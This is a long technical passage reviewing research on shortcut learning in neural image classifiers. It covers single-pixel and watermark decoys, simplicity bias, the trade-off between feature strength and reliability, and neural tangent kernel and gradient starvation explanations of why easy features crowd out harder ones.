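*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises the usual test for texture bias, which combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. A network may follow one cue in such an image because it is more conspicuous, even if it is not a better predictor. The paper recommends suppressing one cue at a time instead. If texture does matter, the tag in the photograph example could be competing mainly with a patch of skin rather than a whole person.

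An object's size and position also affect how hard it is to learn. *Corner Cases* (2025) introduces a dataset of objects that vary in size and position against misleading backgrounds, and concludes that attempts to reduce reliance on decoys should account for size and position.

### Making the tag harder to learn

The linear classifier shows roughly how changes to the tag make it easier or harder to learn. The table shows how much the tag adds to a tagged photograph's score after the first step. The other pixels add noise of about 1.1η.

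| Tag | Score from the tag |
|---|---|
| 100 pixels, full strength, fixed place | 22.5η |
| Varied fonts, each covering 100 of the same 200 pixels | 11.3η |
| Half strength | 5.6η |
| Random choice of 16 separate places | 1.4η |
| Two parts that matter only together | 0 |

Fading the tag to half strength cuts the score to a quarter, because each pixel changes its weight half as much and then contributes half as much through that weight. The score is proportional to the number of pixels times the square of their strength, so a tag with four times the area needs only half the strength to reach the same score.

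Reith and Wandell measured the same trade-off with disks and found that the network's sensitivity grew roughly with the square root of a disk's area. Size also matters when two features compete. Hermann and colleagues made pictures in which the colours of a circle and a square each predicted the label 90% of the time. The larger the circle was relative to the square, the more ResNet-18 relied on the circle's colour.

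In a linear classifier, a tag that moves among 16 places spreads its effect over 16 sets of weights. A convolutional network mostly avoids this problem because the same filter can detect the tag anywhere. When Reith and Wandell's pattern could appear in 16 places instead of one, ResNet-18's sensitivity fell by about half. The ideal observer's sensitivity fell just as much, because noise is more likely to resemble the pattern somewhere when there are more places to check. The linear SVM's sensitivity fell to about a quarter.

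Random placement may hardly matter for a clearly visible mark. Clark and colleagues repeated their cat-and-dog experiment with the watermark in a random place in each picture. When the watermark was no longer paired with dogs, the networks' score fell from 91.8% to 79.3%, about as much as with the fixed watermark. But the watermark's logo and lettering covered 12% of the picture, and the result might be different for a small tag.

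A decoy can also be just a position. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) put a white square of 4×4 pixels in a different place for each class. It compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers on four datasets of small images. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and usually attach a position code to each one, relied on the white square most. All three types of network relied on it more when the learning rate was large.

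Convolutional networks can learn where something is in a picture, even when they pool over the whole picture, which should in theory make them ignore position. Geirhos and colleagues' claim that such a network could not have learned the location of the stars and moons is therefore too strong. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) reports that a convolutional network perfectly classified pictures that differed only in the location of a pattern. Filters give different results at the edge of a picture, and the network can use this to work out positions even far from the edge. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) traces the information to zero-padding, the border of zeros that these networks commonly add around a picture.

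A model's design can prevent it from using some position cues. *Invariance can prevent overfitting and shortcut learning in Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) studies models built from quantum circuits, including some whose output stays the same when a picture is mirrored or turned by 90°. These models cannot tell a patch in one corner from a patch in the next, but they can still tell a patch in the centre from patches in all four corners, because mirroring or turning the picture does not change one into the other.

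Watermarks on real pictures differ in font, size and colour. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) imitated this by giving each class its own text and varying the text's appearance and position. They then took a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on the marked pictures.

In one collection, each of 200 classes had its own web address as a watermark. The test pictures were drawings, embroidery and other depictions of the same kinds of object. The network recognised 38.8% of them without watermarks and 38.2% with the watermark of a wrong class. In another collection, with nine classes, the watermarks were words such as "Copyright" and "Original". Accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds was 77.1%, and it fell to 74.2% when they also had a wrong watermark. Zhao and colleagues call watermarks a weak shortcut and backgrounds a strong one.

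Variation may not be the main reason for this weak effect. The handwritten class numbers in the experiment by Evtimov and colleagues also varied in shape, yet networks that started from random weights learned to depend on them heavily. Zhao and colleagues' network was pretrained, and telling 200 web addresses apart is harder than reading a digit. Training the same network with fixed watermarks would show how much the variation contributed.

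Suppose the tag consists of two marks, each either black or white. They have the same colour in photographs of people and opposite colours in the others. Neither mark by itself gives any information about whether the photograph shows a person, so the classifier has to compare the two, which a linear classifier cannot learn to do.

Requiring both marks to be present does not by itself delay learning. Suppose every photograph of a person has both marks, and the other photographs have only the left mark, only the right mark or neither, equally often. Each mark then averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.33, and its weight starts growing immediately.

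Networks with hidden layers can learn a decoy that depends on relations, as Ross and colleagues' network did with the matching corner pixels.

### A single pixel against an object

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, used a single pixel as the tag to test whether convolutional networks prefer an object's shape when the shape and another feature both identify the class. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels and replaced one of the 50,176 pixels in each. Every class had its own typical place and colour for this pixel, with some random variation in both.

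They trained two networks pretrained on ImageNet, VGG-16 and the much deeper ResNet-101, and tested them in three ways:

| Test pictures | Accuracy (chance is 10%) |
|---|---|
| With the pixel of the right class | nearly 100% |
| With the pixel of another class | at or below chance |
| Without the pixel | near chance, somewhat better for ResNet-101 |

Accuracy below chance means that the networks chose the wrong class because the pixel indicated it. Malhotra and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks from random weights, kept the pictures at their original size or used other versions of gradient descent. Speckled noise whose density depended on the class had a similar effect to the pixel.

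Two further experiments tested whether VGG-16 would do better if it also learned about objects. In one, only three of the ten classes had the pixel added. The network recognised the other seven with nearly 90% accuracy, but for those three it depended completely on the pixel. In the other, the network trained on unaltered pictures until it reached nearly 90% accuracy, then on pictures that contained the pixel. Its accuracy fell to 0% with a wrong pixel and to near chance without one. The network lost an object rule it had already learned, so it cannot have relied on the pixel merely because it learned the pixel first.

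However, the pixel was also the more reliable feature. It identified the class almost perfectly, while a network that used the object was right about 90% of the time. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that networks select features by how well those features predict the class. When only 90% of the training pictures had the pixel, VGG-16 reached about 70% accuracy on pictures without it. When 70% had the pixel, accuracy was higher, though still below that of a network trained without any such pixels. The experiment shows that a network can find and use a tiny cue, but not whether it does so because the cue is easy to learn or because it is reliable.

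*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports a similar trend in a network trained to distinguish zebras from horses, with a watermark on some of the zebra pictures. When a quarter of the zebra pictures in training had the watermark, accuracy on test pictures with and without it differed by 3.6 percentage points. As that share grew, the difference rose to 50 points. By then the network classified every picture without a watermark as a horse, even though a zebra's stripes are themselves an easy feature to learn.

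A convolutional network can find one pixel among 50,176 because its filters can respond to a pixel that differs sharply from its neighbours, wherever it is. In the linear calculation, by contrast, a single pixel would add only 0.225η to the score after the first step, well below the noise of 1.1η. Malhotra and colleagues consider the enlarged pictures a harder test because they contain more pixels, but enlarging a picture also smooths it, which probably made the altered pixel easier for the filters to detect.

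Their last experiment fits this explanation. They replaced VGG-16's first layer with 64 fixed Gabor filters, which respond to edges and bars of a certain width and direction and suppress finer detail. They trained this version on greyscale pictures of the original size. When the filters were tuned to a wavelength of at least four or five pixels, accuracy was about the same whether the picture had the right pixel, a wrong pixel or none.

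The filters reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from about 95% to 70%, partly because they also removed useful detail and the pictures had lost their colour. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that a network would still use a decoy large enough to pass through the filters. A copyright tag with strokes several pixels wide could pass through.

Humans and neural networks find different features easy to learn. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) compared how humans and convolutional networks learn to classify unfamiliar objects. The humans relied on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those predicted the category better.

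## Can an easy feature win even when it is less reliable?

An easy feature can win on artificial data even when it is less reliable. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave networks one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and 49 complex features that were always right. The networks relied on the simple one alone. The single-pixel experiment by Malhotra and colleagues could not separate ease from reliability. To separate them, researchers build data in which they control how reliable each feature is and how easy it is to learn, and controlling ease requires a way to measure it.

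### Measures of an easy feature

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists seven definitions of a simple feature and finds no consensus. These are the measures that matter most for the experiments below:

| Measure | A feature is easier when | Easier example | Harder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pieces | a boundary with fewer straight pieces separates the classes | "yes" above 0, "no" below | "no" in the middle, "yes" on both sides |
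| Strength | it changes the input more | a bold or large tag | a faint or small tag |
| Nesting | fewer nonlinear steps separate it from the input | a number given directly | the same number after three layers of random arithmetic |
| Spatial frequency | brightness changes more slowly across the picture | a sky that darkens towards the top | thin stripes |
| Functional frequency | the right answer changes less often as the input changes | a label that switches once between −1 and 1 | a label that switches six times |
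| Untrained readout | it is easier to read off from an untrained network | colour | texture |

For the untrained readout, researchers leave a network's random weights as they are and train only a final linear layer to predict the feature.

Paren expects such measures to agree in most practical cases, because each roughly reflects how much information it takes to describe a rule. A copyright tag is an exception: it is hard by spatial frequency, because its thin strokes have a high frequency, but easy by the count of straight pieces, because one template and one threshold are enough to detect it. Networks also relied almost completely on a single altered pixel, which is the sharpest pattern a picture can contain. A decoy can therefore be easy without having a low spatial frequency.

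### One simple feature against 249

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by counting the straight cuts needed to separate the classes. Each of their examples is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, and each number is one feature. For a linear feature, positive examples have values from 0.1 to 1 and negative examples have values from −1 to −0.1, so one cut at 0 separates the classes. A slab feature divides the range into regions that alternate between the classes, so five slabs need four cuts and seven need six.

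In one dataset, each example had 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs. Any one of them was enough to classify every example correctly. The researchers then rotated the data at random, so each input to the network was a mixture of all 50 features.

To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled one feature at a time, replacing its value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. The network's answers become no better than chance if it relies only on that feature, and stay the same if it doesn't use the feature.

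Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once had no effect on their answers and left their confidence essentially the same. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the linear feature when there were 249 slab features.

The networks could learn the slab features. When the researchers removed the linear feature and kept the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the slabs. The result also held when no feature was linear. When the data had one five-slab feature and many seven-slab features, the networks used only the five-slab feature.

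Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. In the proof, the first input is +1 or −1, the same as the label. The second is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1 for positive ones, so separating the classes with it takes two cuts. The other inputs are noise. After a few steps of training, the weights on the first input are much larger than those on the second, which have barely moved from their random starting values.

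The network still relies on the first input when the gap between the classes is much narrower on that input than on the second. The second input is then easier by strength, but the first needs fewer cuts. A further experiment set up a similar conflict between ten five-slab features and ten seven-slab features, whose gaps were three times as wide. The researchers used adversarial training, which is meant to make a network resist small changes to its input and should reward wide gaps, but the networks still did not use the seven-slab features.

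Learning the complex features first only partly kept a network from relying on the simple one. The researchers took a network that already classified by seven-slab features and kept training it on data that also had a linear feature. It began to use the linear feature as well. When they started instead from a blend of that network's weights and random weights that was at least half random, the network ended up using only the linear feature.

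### Digits joined to photographs

Shah and colleagues also built a version with images by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every picture in one class joined a 0 to a car, and every picture in the other joined a 1 to a truck. They trained four well-known convolutional networks on 50,000 of these pictures.

All four networks relied only on the digits. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the networks scored between 0.50 and 0.52 after the researchers shuffled the digits, and 1.00 after they shuffled the photographs. Other pairs of digits and objects gave nearly the same result.

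The digits were also slightly more reliable in practice. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs, while the digits allowed 100%. The experiment therefore shows that an easy feature can completely displace a harder one that is almost as reliable, but not that it can displace a more reliable one.

Some networks do use the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same pictures and reports that networks generally use the CIFAR half, if their top-ranked components are taken as the most important features. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which concerns the answers that ordinary training produces.

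### When the simple feature is wrong more often

Shah and colleagues made the simple linear feature less reliable by moving 10% of the examples into a narrow band around 0, where the feature's value does not predict the class. Half of these examples fall on the wrong side of the cut, so the feature is right 95% of the time. The other 49 features had seven slabs each and were always right.

The researchers trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples and searched 180 combinations of training settings for each, choosing whichever worked best on separate data. The results were much the same for all six:

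| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 98.4% to 99.9% |
| New examples | 94.0% to 94.9% |
| New examples, linear feature shuffled | about 50% |

The networks got most of the exceptions right in training, but they must have memorised these examples, because they did no better on new examples than the linear feature alone allows. Without the linear feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on new examples. Adding a less reliable feature therefore made the networks less accurate, even on new data from the same source as the training data.

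The reliabilities of 95% and 100% match those in the invented copyright tag example, but the exceptions differ. Suppose a network's score is proportional to the linear feature and reaches 3 when the feature is 0.55, the middle of its positive range. In the ambiguous band the score stays between −0.55 and 0.55, so a wrong answer there has a loss of at most about 1.0. By contrast, the tag rule gives an untagged photograph of a person a strong score for the wrong class, with a loss of about 3. Such exceptions put much more pressure on the network to learn something else, so the experiment may overstate how easily a 95% tag would win.

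Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used data without an ambiguous band. Each example was a string of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum can detect. The other 16 contained a hard one, which requires an XOR computation, like checking whether two pixels match. The hard feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in every dataset, while the easy one's reliability ranged from 50% to 100%. To see whether a fully connected network used a given feature, they tested it on data in which only that feature still predicted the label.

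When the easy feature was unreliable, the network relied on the hard one. But it switched before the two were equally reliable, and it already relied more on the easy feature when that feature was 80% reliable. Both reliability and ease therefore affected which feature the network relied on.

The researchers trained on only 256 examples, which makes a hard rule difficult for any method to learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that more data can shift the balance towards the complex feature. For the slabs, 40,000 examples alone were not enough to shift it.

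### Strength against reliability

In the experiments so far, the easy and hard features needed different kinds of rule. Hermann and colleagues made the rules equally simple and varied only the strength. For each example they drew two numbers, a decoy (z_s) and an object feature (z_c). Each tended to be positive when the label was +1 and negative when it was −1. The further apart they set a number's averages for the two labels, the more often its sign matched the label.

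They then multiplied each number by a strength, α_s or α_c, and by a random direction in a space of 100 inputs, and added the results:

x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

The directions w_s and w_c have the same length, so only the ratio α_s/α_c determines which feature is stronger. At a ratio of 64, a given change in the decoy moves the input 64 times as far as the same change in the object feature.

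They test each trained network on 900 artificial inputs. If ŷ is its answer, +1 or −1, the reliance score is equivalent to

reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|

The score is 1 if the network follows only the decoy, −1 if it follows only the object feature, and 0 if it follows both equally. The shortcut bias is this score minus the ideal classifier's score.

When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the stronger one. When the decoy was 64 times as strong as the object feature, they still had a shortcut bias even though the decoy was right 85% of the time and the object feature 90%. Hermann and colleagues conclude that a large enough difference in strength can make networks rely more on the less reliable feature.

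A network can have a positive bias towards the decoy and still follow the object feature more often. The two features in these data are correlated within each class. When the decoy is 85% reliable and the object feature is 90% reliable, the ideal classifier gives the object feature about two and a half times the weight of the decoy, which corresponds to a reliance of about −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.53, as in one of the paper's examples, would then have a reliance of −0.14. It would use the decoy far too much but still follow the object feature slightly more often. Shuffling, as in the slab experiments, shows more clearly which feature a network depends on.

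Deeper networks also had a larger bias at the same setting. In a separate comparison with equally reliable features and a 32-fold difference in strength, networks with a nonlinear step between layers had a larger bias than linear ones, which had little. A single hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0, was enough to produce a bias. The same paper supports this difference with a proof based on approximations for very wide networks.

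A linear network can compensate for a difference in strength by giving the stronger feature a smaller weight. This seems to conflict with the result of Puli and colleagues, whose linear model relied on the larger but less reliable cue, but their model could memorise the exceptions by their noise. The two-feature data used by Hermann and colleagues had no noise inputs, so a linear network couldn't get the exceptions right one by one. They also trained with squared error instead of log-loss.

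In pictures, an object's size is the counterpart of strength. In the pictures with a circle four times as large as the square, ResNet-18 was biased towards the circle's colour even when that colour was less reliable than the square's.

### Which visual cues win

A picture usually contains several cues. To find out which ones a network learns, two teams built pictures in which colour, shape and other properties predicted the label equally well.

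Hermann and Lampinen drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures in which two of these properties always matched the label, and measured how accurately a linear readout could recover each property from the trained network. The readout recovered colour more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture. In some cases, training made the less recoverable property harder to recover, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

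Readouts from the untrained networks had already given the same order, so one could have predicted the winner before training. But a readout shows only what information a network contains, which may not be what its answers depend on.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which cue a network follows when several cues predict the class equally well in training. For example, every training picture of class 1 might show a small red triangle, and every picture of class 2 a medium-sized blue square. In the test pictures the cues disagreed, so a network that put a small blue triangle in class 2 was following colour. If each cue has three possible values, a network that follows one cue perfectly will agree with each of the others a third of the time, by chance.

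One experiment used simple shapes on a black background and varied their colour, size, shape and orientation. A fully connected network and a vision transformer followed colour almost perfectly and were at chance on the other features. ResNet20, a convolutional network, also relied mainly on colour but picked up some of the other cues. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the label, the networks relied on size instead.

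The researchers compared this order with two other measurements on ResNet20. First, they looked for the smallest version of the network that could learn to label the training pictures by a given cue with less than 1% error. Second, they took a network that followed one cue, disturbed its weights and retrained it on the pictures in which all cues agreed. They ranked a cue higher if the network still followed it after a larger disturbance.

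| Cue | Order of use in ResNet20 | Weights in the smallest sufficient network | Rank for resisting disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Size | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | over 273,000 | 4 |

The smallest sufficient network predicts the order exactly. The disturbance test wrongly ranks shape above size, so it predicts the extremes of the order well but not the middle.

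### From artificial data to photographs

Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces, in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. All three types of network used ethnicity most, followed by gender and then age, but no cue dominated as colour had. The three cues together did not account for the networks' accuracy, and the researchers suspect the networks also used something nobody had labelled. Photographs contain many partly useful cues, so a network trained on them is less likely to depend on just one.

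The strongest evidence that ease can outweigh reliability in photographs comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 1,200 of these pictures to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The type of bird matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more reliable, the network did better on pictures in which bird and background agreed and much worse on pictures in which they conflicted. An ideal classifier would have changed its answers far less. A network trained to judge attractiveness in celebrity portraits also relied too much on smiles, though attractiveness is not a clearly defined object feature.

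The comparison with the ideal classifier is somewhat unfair, because the ideal classifier can identify the type of bird with certainty. A network trained on 1,200 pictures often cannot, and using the background may be reasonable when the bird is hard to identify. Part of the apparent bias could come from having so few training examples.

The researchers got more direct evidence by changing the pictures. Networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, or when the background had patches missing, no colour or added noise. These changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, although pretraining reduced the reliance on the background.

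Blurring the background, which removes its high spatial frequencies, also made networks rely more on the bird. If low spatial frequency were enough to make a cue easy, networks should still have relied heavily on the blurred background. But blurring also removes information about the scene, so this is only weak evidence against the frequency measure.

Even Waterbirds is partly artificial, because a program combined the birds and the backgrounds. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that most studies use constructed data because nobody has a precise definition of a feature in an ordinary photograph. They ask whether a network depends on only a few directions in its input while other useful directions go unused, which avoids having to name any features.

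A pretrained ResNet-50 turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers, and a small network learned to classify photographs from those numbers. On photographs from two ImageNet classes, the small network was right 93% of the time. The researchers then took the value along a single direction in the space of these numbers from one photograph and everything else from another. The network's answer matched the class of the first photograph 90% of the time and that of the second 50% of the time, which is chance. On Waterbirds, three directions were enough to determine the network's answer in the same way. New networks could still reach high accuracy using only the directions that the first network had made little use of.

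This shows that networks leave useful information unused on real photographs too, but not that they choose decoys. A direction in the space of the 2,048 numbers the pretrained network computes may combine the bird's beak, its colour and the water behind it. That network has also already extracted these features, which is the difficult part.

Recent tests have not closed this gap. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* placed white squares in small images and left naturally occurring decoys to future work. Paren's 2026 experiments used strings of ones and zeros.

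### Is "simple" just a name for what networks prefer?

If a simple feature is defined as whatever a network learns most readily, then saying that networks tend to learn simple features is true by definition and explains nothing. Some definitions come close to this. Li and colleagues call one feature a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it more when the two conflict. That is a sensible way to detect a shortcut, but it cannot explain why the model relies on it.

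The count of straight pieces avoids the problem, because we can compute it for a slab feature before training any network. This is rarely practical outside toy data. Shah and colleagues treated digits as the simple feature, compared with cars and trucks, because this is intuitively plausible. They did not count the pieces for either.

Strength also passes the test when the researchers set it themselves, as with the 64-fold ratio or the size of the circle. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues first found that the network used the background more than an ideal classifier would, and inferred that the background was easier. That inference is circular on its own. They avoided the problem in later experiments by choosing changes that should make the background harder to use, then checking whether networks used it less.

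The smallest sufficient network is a borderline case. Scimeca and colleagues meant it to estimate how long a description each cue needs, but they found it by training networks of the same design as the one whose preference they wanted to explain. If orientation is hard for these networks to learn for some reason other than the length of its description, it will both look complex and lose to other cues. The measure still has some independent content, because the researchers trained on one cue at a time and the result predicted which cue would win when all were present.

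A readout taken before the network is trained can fail to predict which feature the trained network will rely on. The readout also depends on the network's design and on the pictures. In the study by Hermann and Lampinen, shape beat texture, whereas others have found that networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. A ranking of features from one set of drawings therefore may not hold for another set.

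*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a decoy's availability in a trained model and found that it rose when the decoy predicted the label more often. Because the measure changes with reliability, it cannot show that ease matters separately. On Waterbirds, it could also miss a decoy if the network learned another one first.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, compared how strongly the outputs of CLIP models react to gradual and to fine variation in a picture. A higher ratio of the first to the second means a stronger bias towards simple functions. They made the nonlinear step in one model progressively smoother, which should strengthen the bias, and the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42. An older measure, based on the model's overall sensitivity, stayed at about 0.31. These results support the new measure only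 if smoothing does strengthen the bias, and one would want a measure to establish that in the first place.

Which features are easy also depends on the type of network. Paren trained networks to decide whether certain positions in a string held an odd or even number of ones, without telling them which positions mattered. Longer strings made the task harder, and wrong labels made it less reliable. Transformers coped better with wrong labels but had trouble with long strings, even with plenty of data. Fully connected networks showed the opposite pattern. The comparison is rough, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) links simplicity bias to ReLU units in particular, and reports tasks on which networks with learned units do better.

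We therefore can't say that a copyright tag is easier to learn than a person without first choosing a measure of ease and specifying the kind of network. For a network with random weights, we can use the single template and the strength of the tag's first training signal as the measure. For a pretrained network, we could freeze the weights and compare how many examples a linear readout needs to detect the tag and the person. The person might take fewer examples, and the usual argument would then predict that the network does not adopt the tag.

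## How does learning the easy rule hold back the hard one?

A network trained by gradient descent learns to detect a copyright tag before it learns to detect a person. Once it has learned the tag, the training photographs push its weights less strongly towards detecting people. This can slow learning so much that training ends before the network has a useful person detector. If the tag only had a head start and didn't weaken the push, longer training would make up for the delay.

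### Learning speeds in a very wide network

The neural tangent kernel gives the clearest account of learning speed. When gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise one photograph's score, it also changes the scores of other photographs. The change is large for photographs the network processes like the first one and very small for those it processes differently. The kernel is a table of these influences, with one entry for every pair of training photographs. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little that the table stays almost the same throughout training.

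Linear algebra splits such a table into separate patterns, called eigenvectors. A pattern gives every training photograph a number, for example +1 if it has a tag and −1 if it doesn't. Each pattern has a strength λ, called its eigenvalue, which is large when a correction to one photograph in the pattern also corrects the others. If training minimises the squared error in small steps, the error in pattern i shrinks at a fixed rate:

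error in pattern i at time t = starting error × exp(−η·λ_i·t)

Here η is the step size. A fixed tag makes a strong pattern because a correction for one tagged photograph works for all of them. People vary too much for a correction from one photograph of a person to work for all the others.

Suppose η = 1, the tag's pattern has strength λ = 1, and the person's has strength λ = 0.05. A pattern is 99% learned when exp(−λt) has fallen to 0.01, at t = 4.6/λ. This takes 4.6 time units for the tag and 92 for the person. When the network has learned 99% of the tag's pattern, it has learned 21% of the person's.

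In this description no pattern affects another, so the weak pattern takes 92 units whether or not the strong one exists. But patterns are not the same as features, because features can overlap. In the invented example, tag and person agree on 95% of the photographs. If a linear classifier has just two inputs, one for the tag and one for the person, each scaled to have the strength above if it were the only input, then its kernel has two patterns. One has strength 1.04 and is mostly what tag and person have in common. The other has strength 0.009 and is mostly the difference between them, which is close to zero except on the 500 exceptions.

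The table shows how much each input contributes to the score of a tagged photograph of a person, where the target score is 1:

| Time | From the tag | From the person |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 92 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 505 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The classifier relies on the tag early and drops it later. It gets the exceptions wrong until about time 66, when the person's contribution overtakes the tag's. The tag also slows learning of the person input, which is 99% learned at time 505 rather than at time 92, as it would be on its own. Learning takes longer because, once the classifier uses the tag, mainly the exceptions still show that the person is the better predictor.

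### Why common groups get strong patterns

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* relates a pattern's strength to the make-up of the training data. The paper analyses a linear network on data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The clusters in which the decoy agrees with the label hold most of the examples. If the directions from zero to the cluster centres are all at right angles, the pattern that belongs to a cluster has this strength:

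strength = average spread within clusters + share of the data × (distance of the centre from zero)²

The network therefore learns the directions of the large clusters first. Suppose two large clusters each hold 47.5% of the data and two small clusters of exceptions each hold 2.5%, all at distance 1 from zero and with a spread of 0.1. The strengths are then 0.575 for the large clusters and 0.125 for the small ones.

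The preference for large clusters also survives training. Under squared error, the finished network gives each cluster's direction the following weight:

weight = (share × distance) / (average spread + share × distance²)

In the same example, the weight is 0.83 for a large cluster and 0.20 for a small one. Without spread, both weights would be 1 and cluster size wouldn't matter. With spread, a large weight on any direction adds noise to every example's score. If the direction helps with only 2.5% of the examples, the harm from that noise soon exceeds the benefit of increasing the weight.

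This second formula describes the best linear fit to the data, and any method that finds that fit arrives at the same weights. Learning the large clusters first therefore does not cause the lasting preference for them, although the two occur together here.

The researchers checked whether nonlinear networks behave similarly. They trained a small convolutional network on digits, with a patch in the corner of 95% of the digits 0 to 4 and 5% of the digits 5 to 9. Heatmaps of the separate patterns showed that the strong ones concentrated on the patch, or on the background in the Waterbirds dataset. In a fully connected network, enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels aligned the decoy more closely with the strong patterns, as the linear theory predicts.

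A test with a pretrained ResNet-18 is harder to interpret. On Waterbirds and the CelebA celebrity portraits, the labels the network had learned fitted the strong patterns better than the true labels did. But the researchers had found those learned labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the test starts from the network's existing bias.

Pattern strength also doesn't perfectly predict how much the network relies on a feature. In the formulas above, moving a cluster's centre further from zero always raises the pattern's strength but can lower the direction's final weight. A feature can therefore be quick to learn without having the largest weight in the finished network.

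### How much push remains once the network uses the tag

With the log-loss, a photograph pushes on the weights in proportion to

pull = 1 / (1 + e^m)

where m is its margin. The pull is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.95 at a margin of −3. A tag detector raises the margin of a tagged portrait, and this reduces the portrait's pull on every other part of the network, including the part that might learn to detect people.

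Suppose the network has learned only the tag, and a fraction q of the photographs are exceptions. Its margin is m on the ordinary photographs and −m on the exceptions. A larger m lowers the loss on the ordinary photographs and raises it on the exceptions. The two forces balance when

(1 − q) / (1 + e^m) = q / (1 + e^(−m))

which gives m = log((1 − q)/q). At that margin, each ordinary photograph has a pull of q and each exception has a pull of 1 − q. In the calculation for the tag's weight, the ordinary photographs and the exceptions pull in opposite directions and cancel. A person detector would be right on all of them, so for the person the pulls add up:

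average pull towards the person = (1 − q)·q + q·(1 − q) = 2q(1 − q)

| Share of exceptions | Margin from the tag | Average pull towards the person | Compared with the start of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.32 | 64% |
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.095 | 19% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.020 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

When 5% of the photographs are exceptions, those 500 together contribute as much to the gradient as the other 9,500. The person detector still learns at about a fifth of its original speed. When only 0.1% are exceptions, it learns 250 times more slowly than at the start, and a training run of ordinary length may end before it becomes useful.

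With squared error, as with log-loss, the best tag-only rule leaves 19% of the original push towards the person when 5% of the photographs are exceptions. This is why the person took about five times as long to learn in the earlier table.

Without exceptions, no balance exists, so the tag's margin keeps growing and the pull towards the person fades towards zero. Something similar can happen when a network memorises the exceptions, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did. Memorised exceptions have large positive margins, so they no longer pull the network towards the person or hold back the tag.

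### Gradient starvation

Researchers call this slowing gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for cases where the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones.

They also worked out learning times for a network with one hidden layer and log-loss. They made strong assumptions, including that the two classes activate separate hidden units and that each class consists of copies of a single example. Under these assumptions, the time to reach a given confidence on a class is roughly inversely proportional to the product of the class's frequency and the size of its inputs. If two classes have inputs of the same size but one has twice as many examples, the network takes about half as long to learn it.

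Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the term a formal definition. Let s_1 be the strength of feature 1, and let z_2 be the amount by which feature 2 adds to the margins once training has finished. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz_2 / d(s_1²) < 0

Strengthening feature 1 reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. Here, a feature is one of the kernel's separate patterns.

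They proved that starvation occurs in a very wide network with two classes, log-loss and a small penalty on large weights. Feature 1 has to be the stronger of the two, and the features must overlap slightly, so that each mainly serves its own group of examples but also counts a little in the other group. The argument runs as follows:

1. Strengthening feature 1 raises the margins of its own examples, and to a lesser extent those of the other group.
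2. The higher margins reduce the pull of the other group's examples.
3. The network's final response to feature 2 depends mainly on that pull, so it shrinks.

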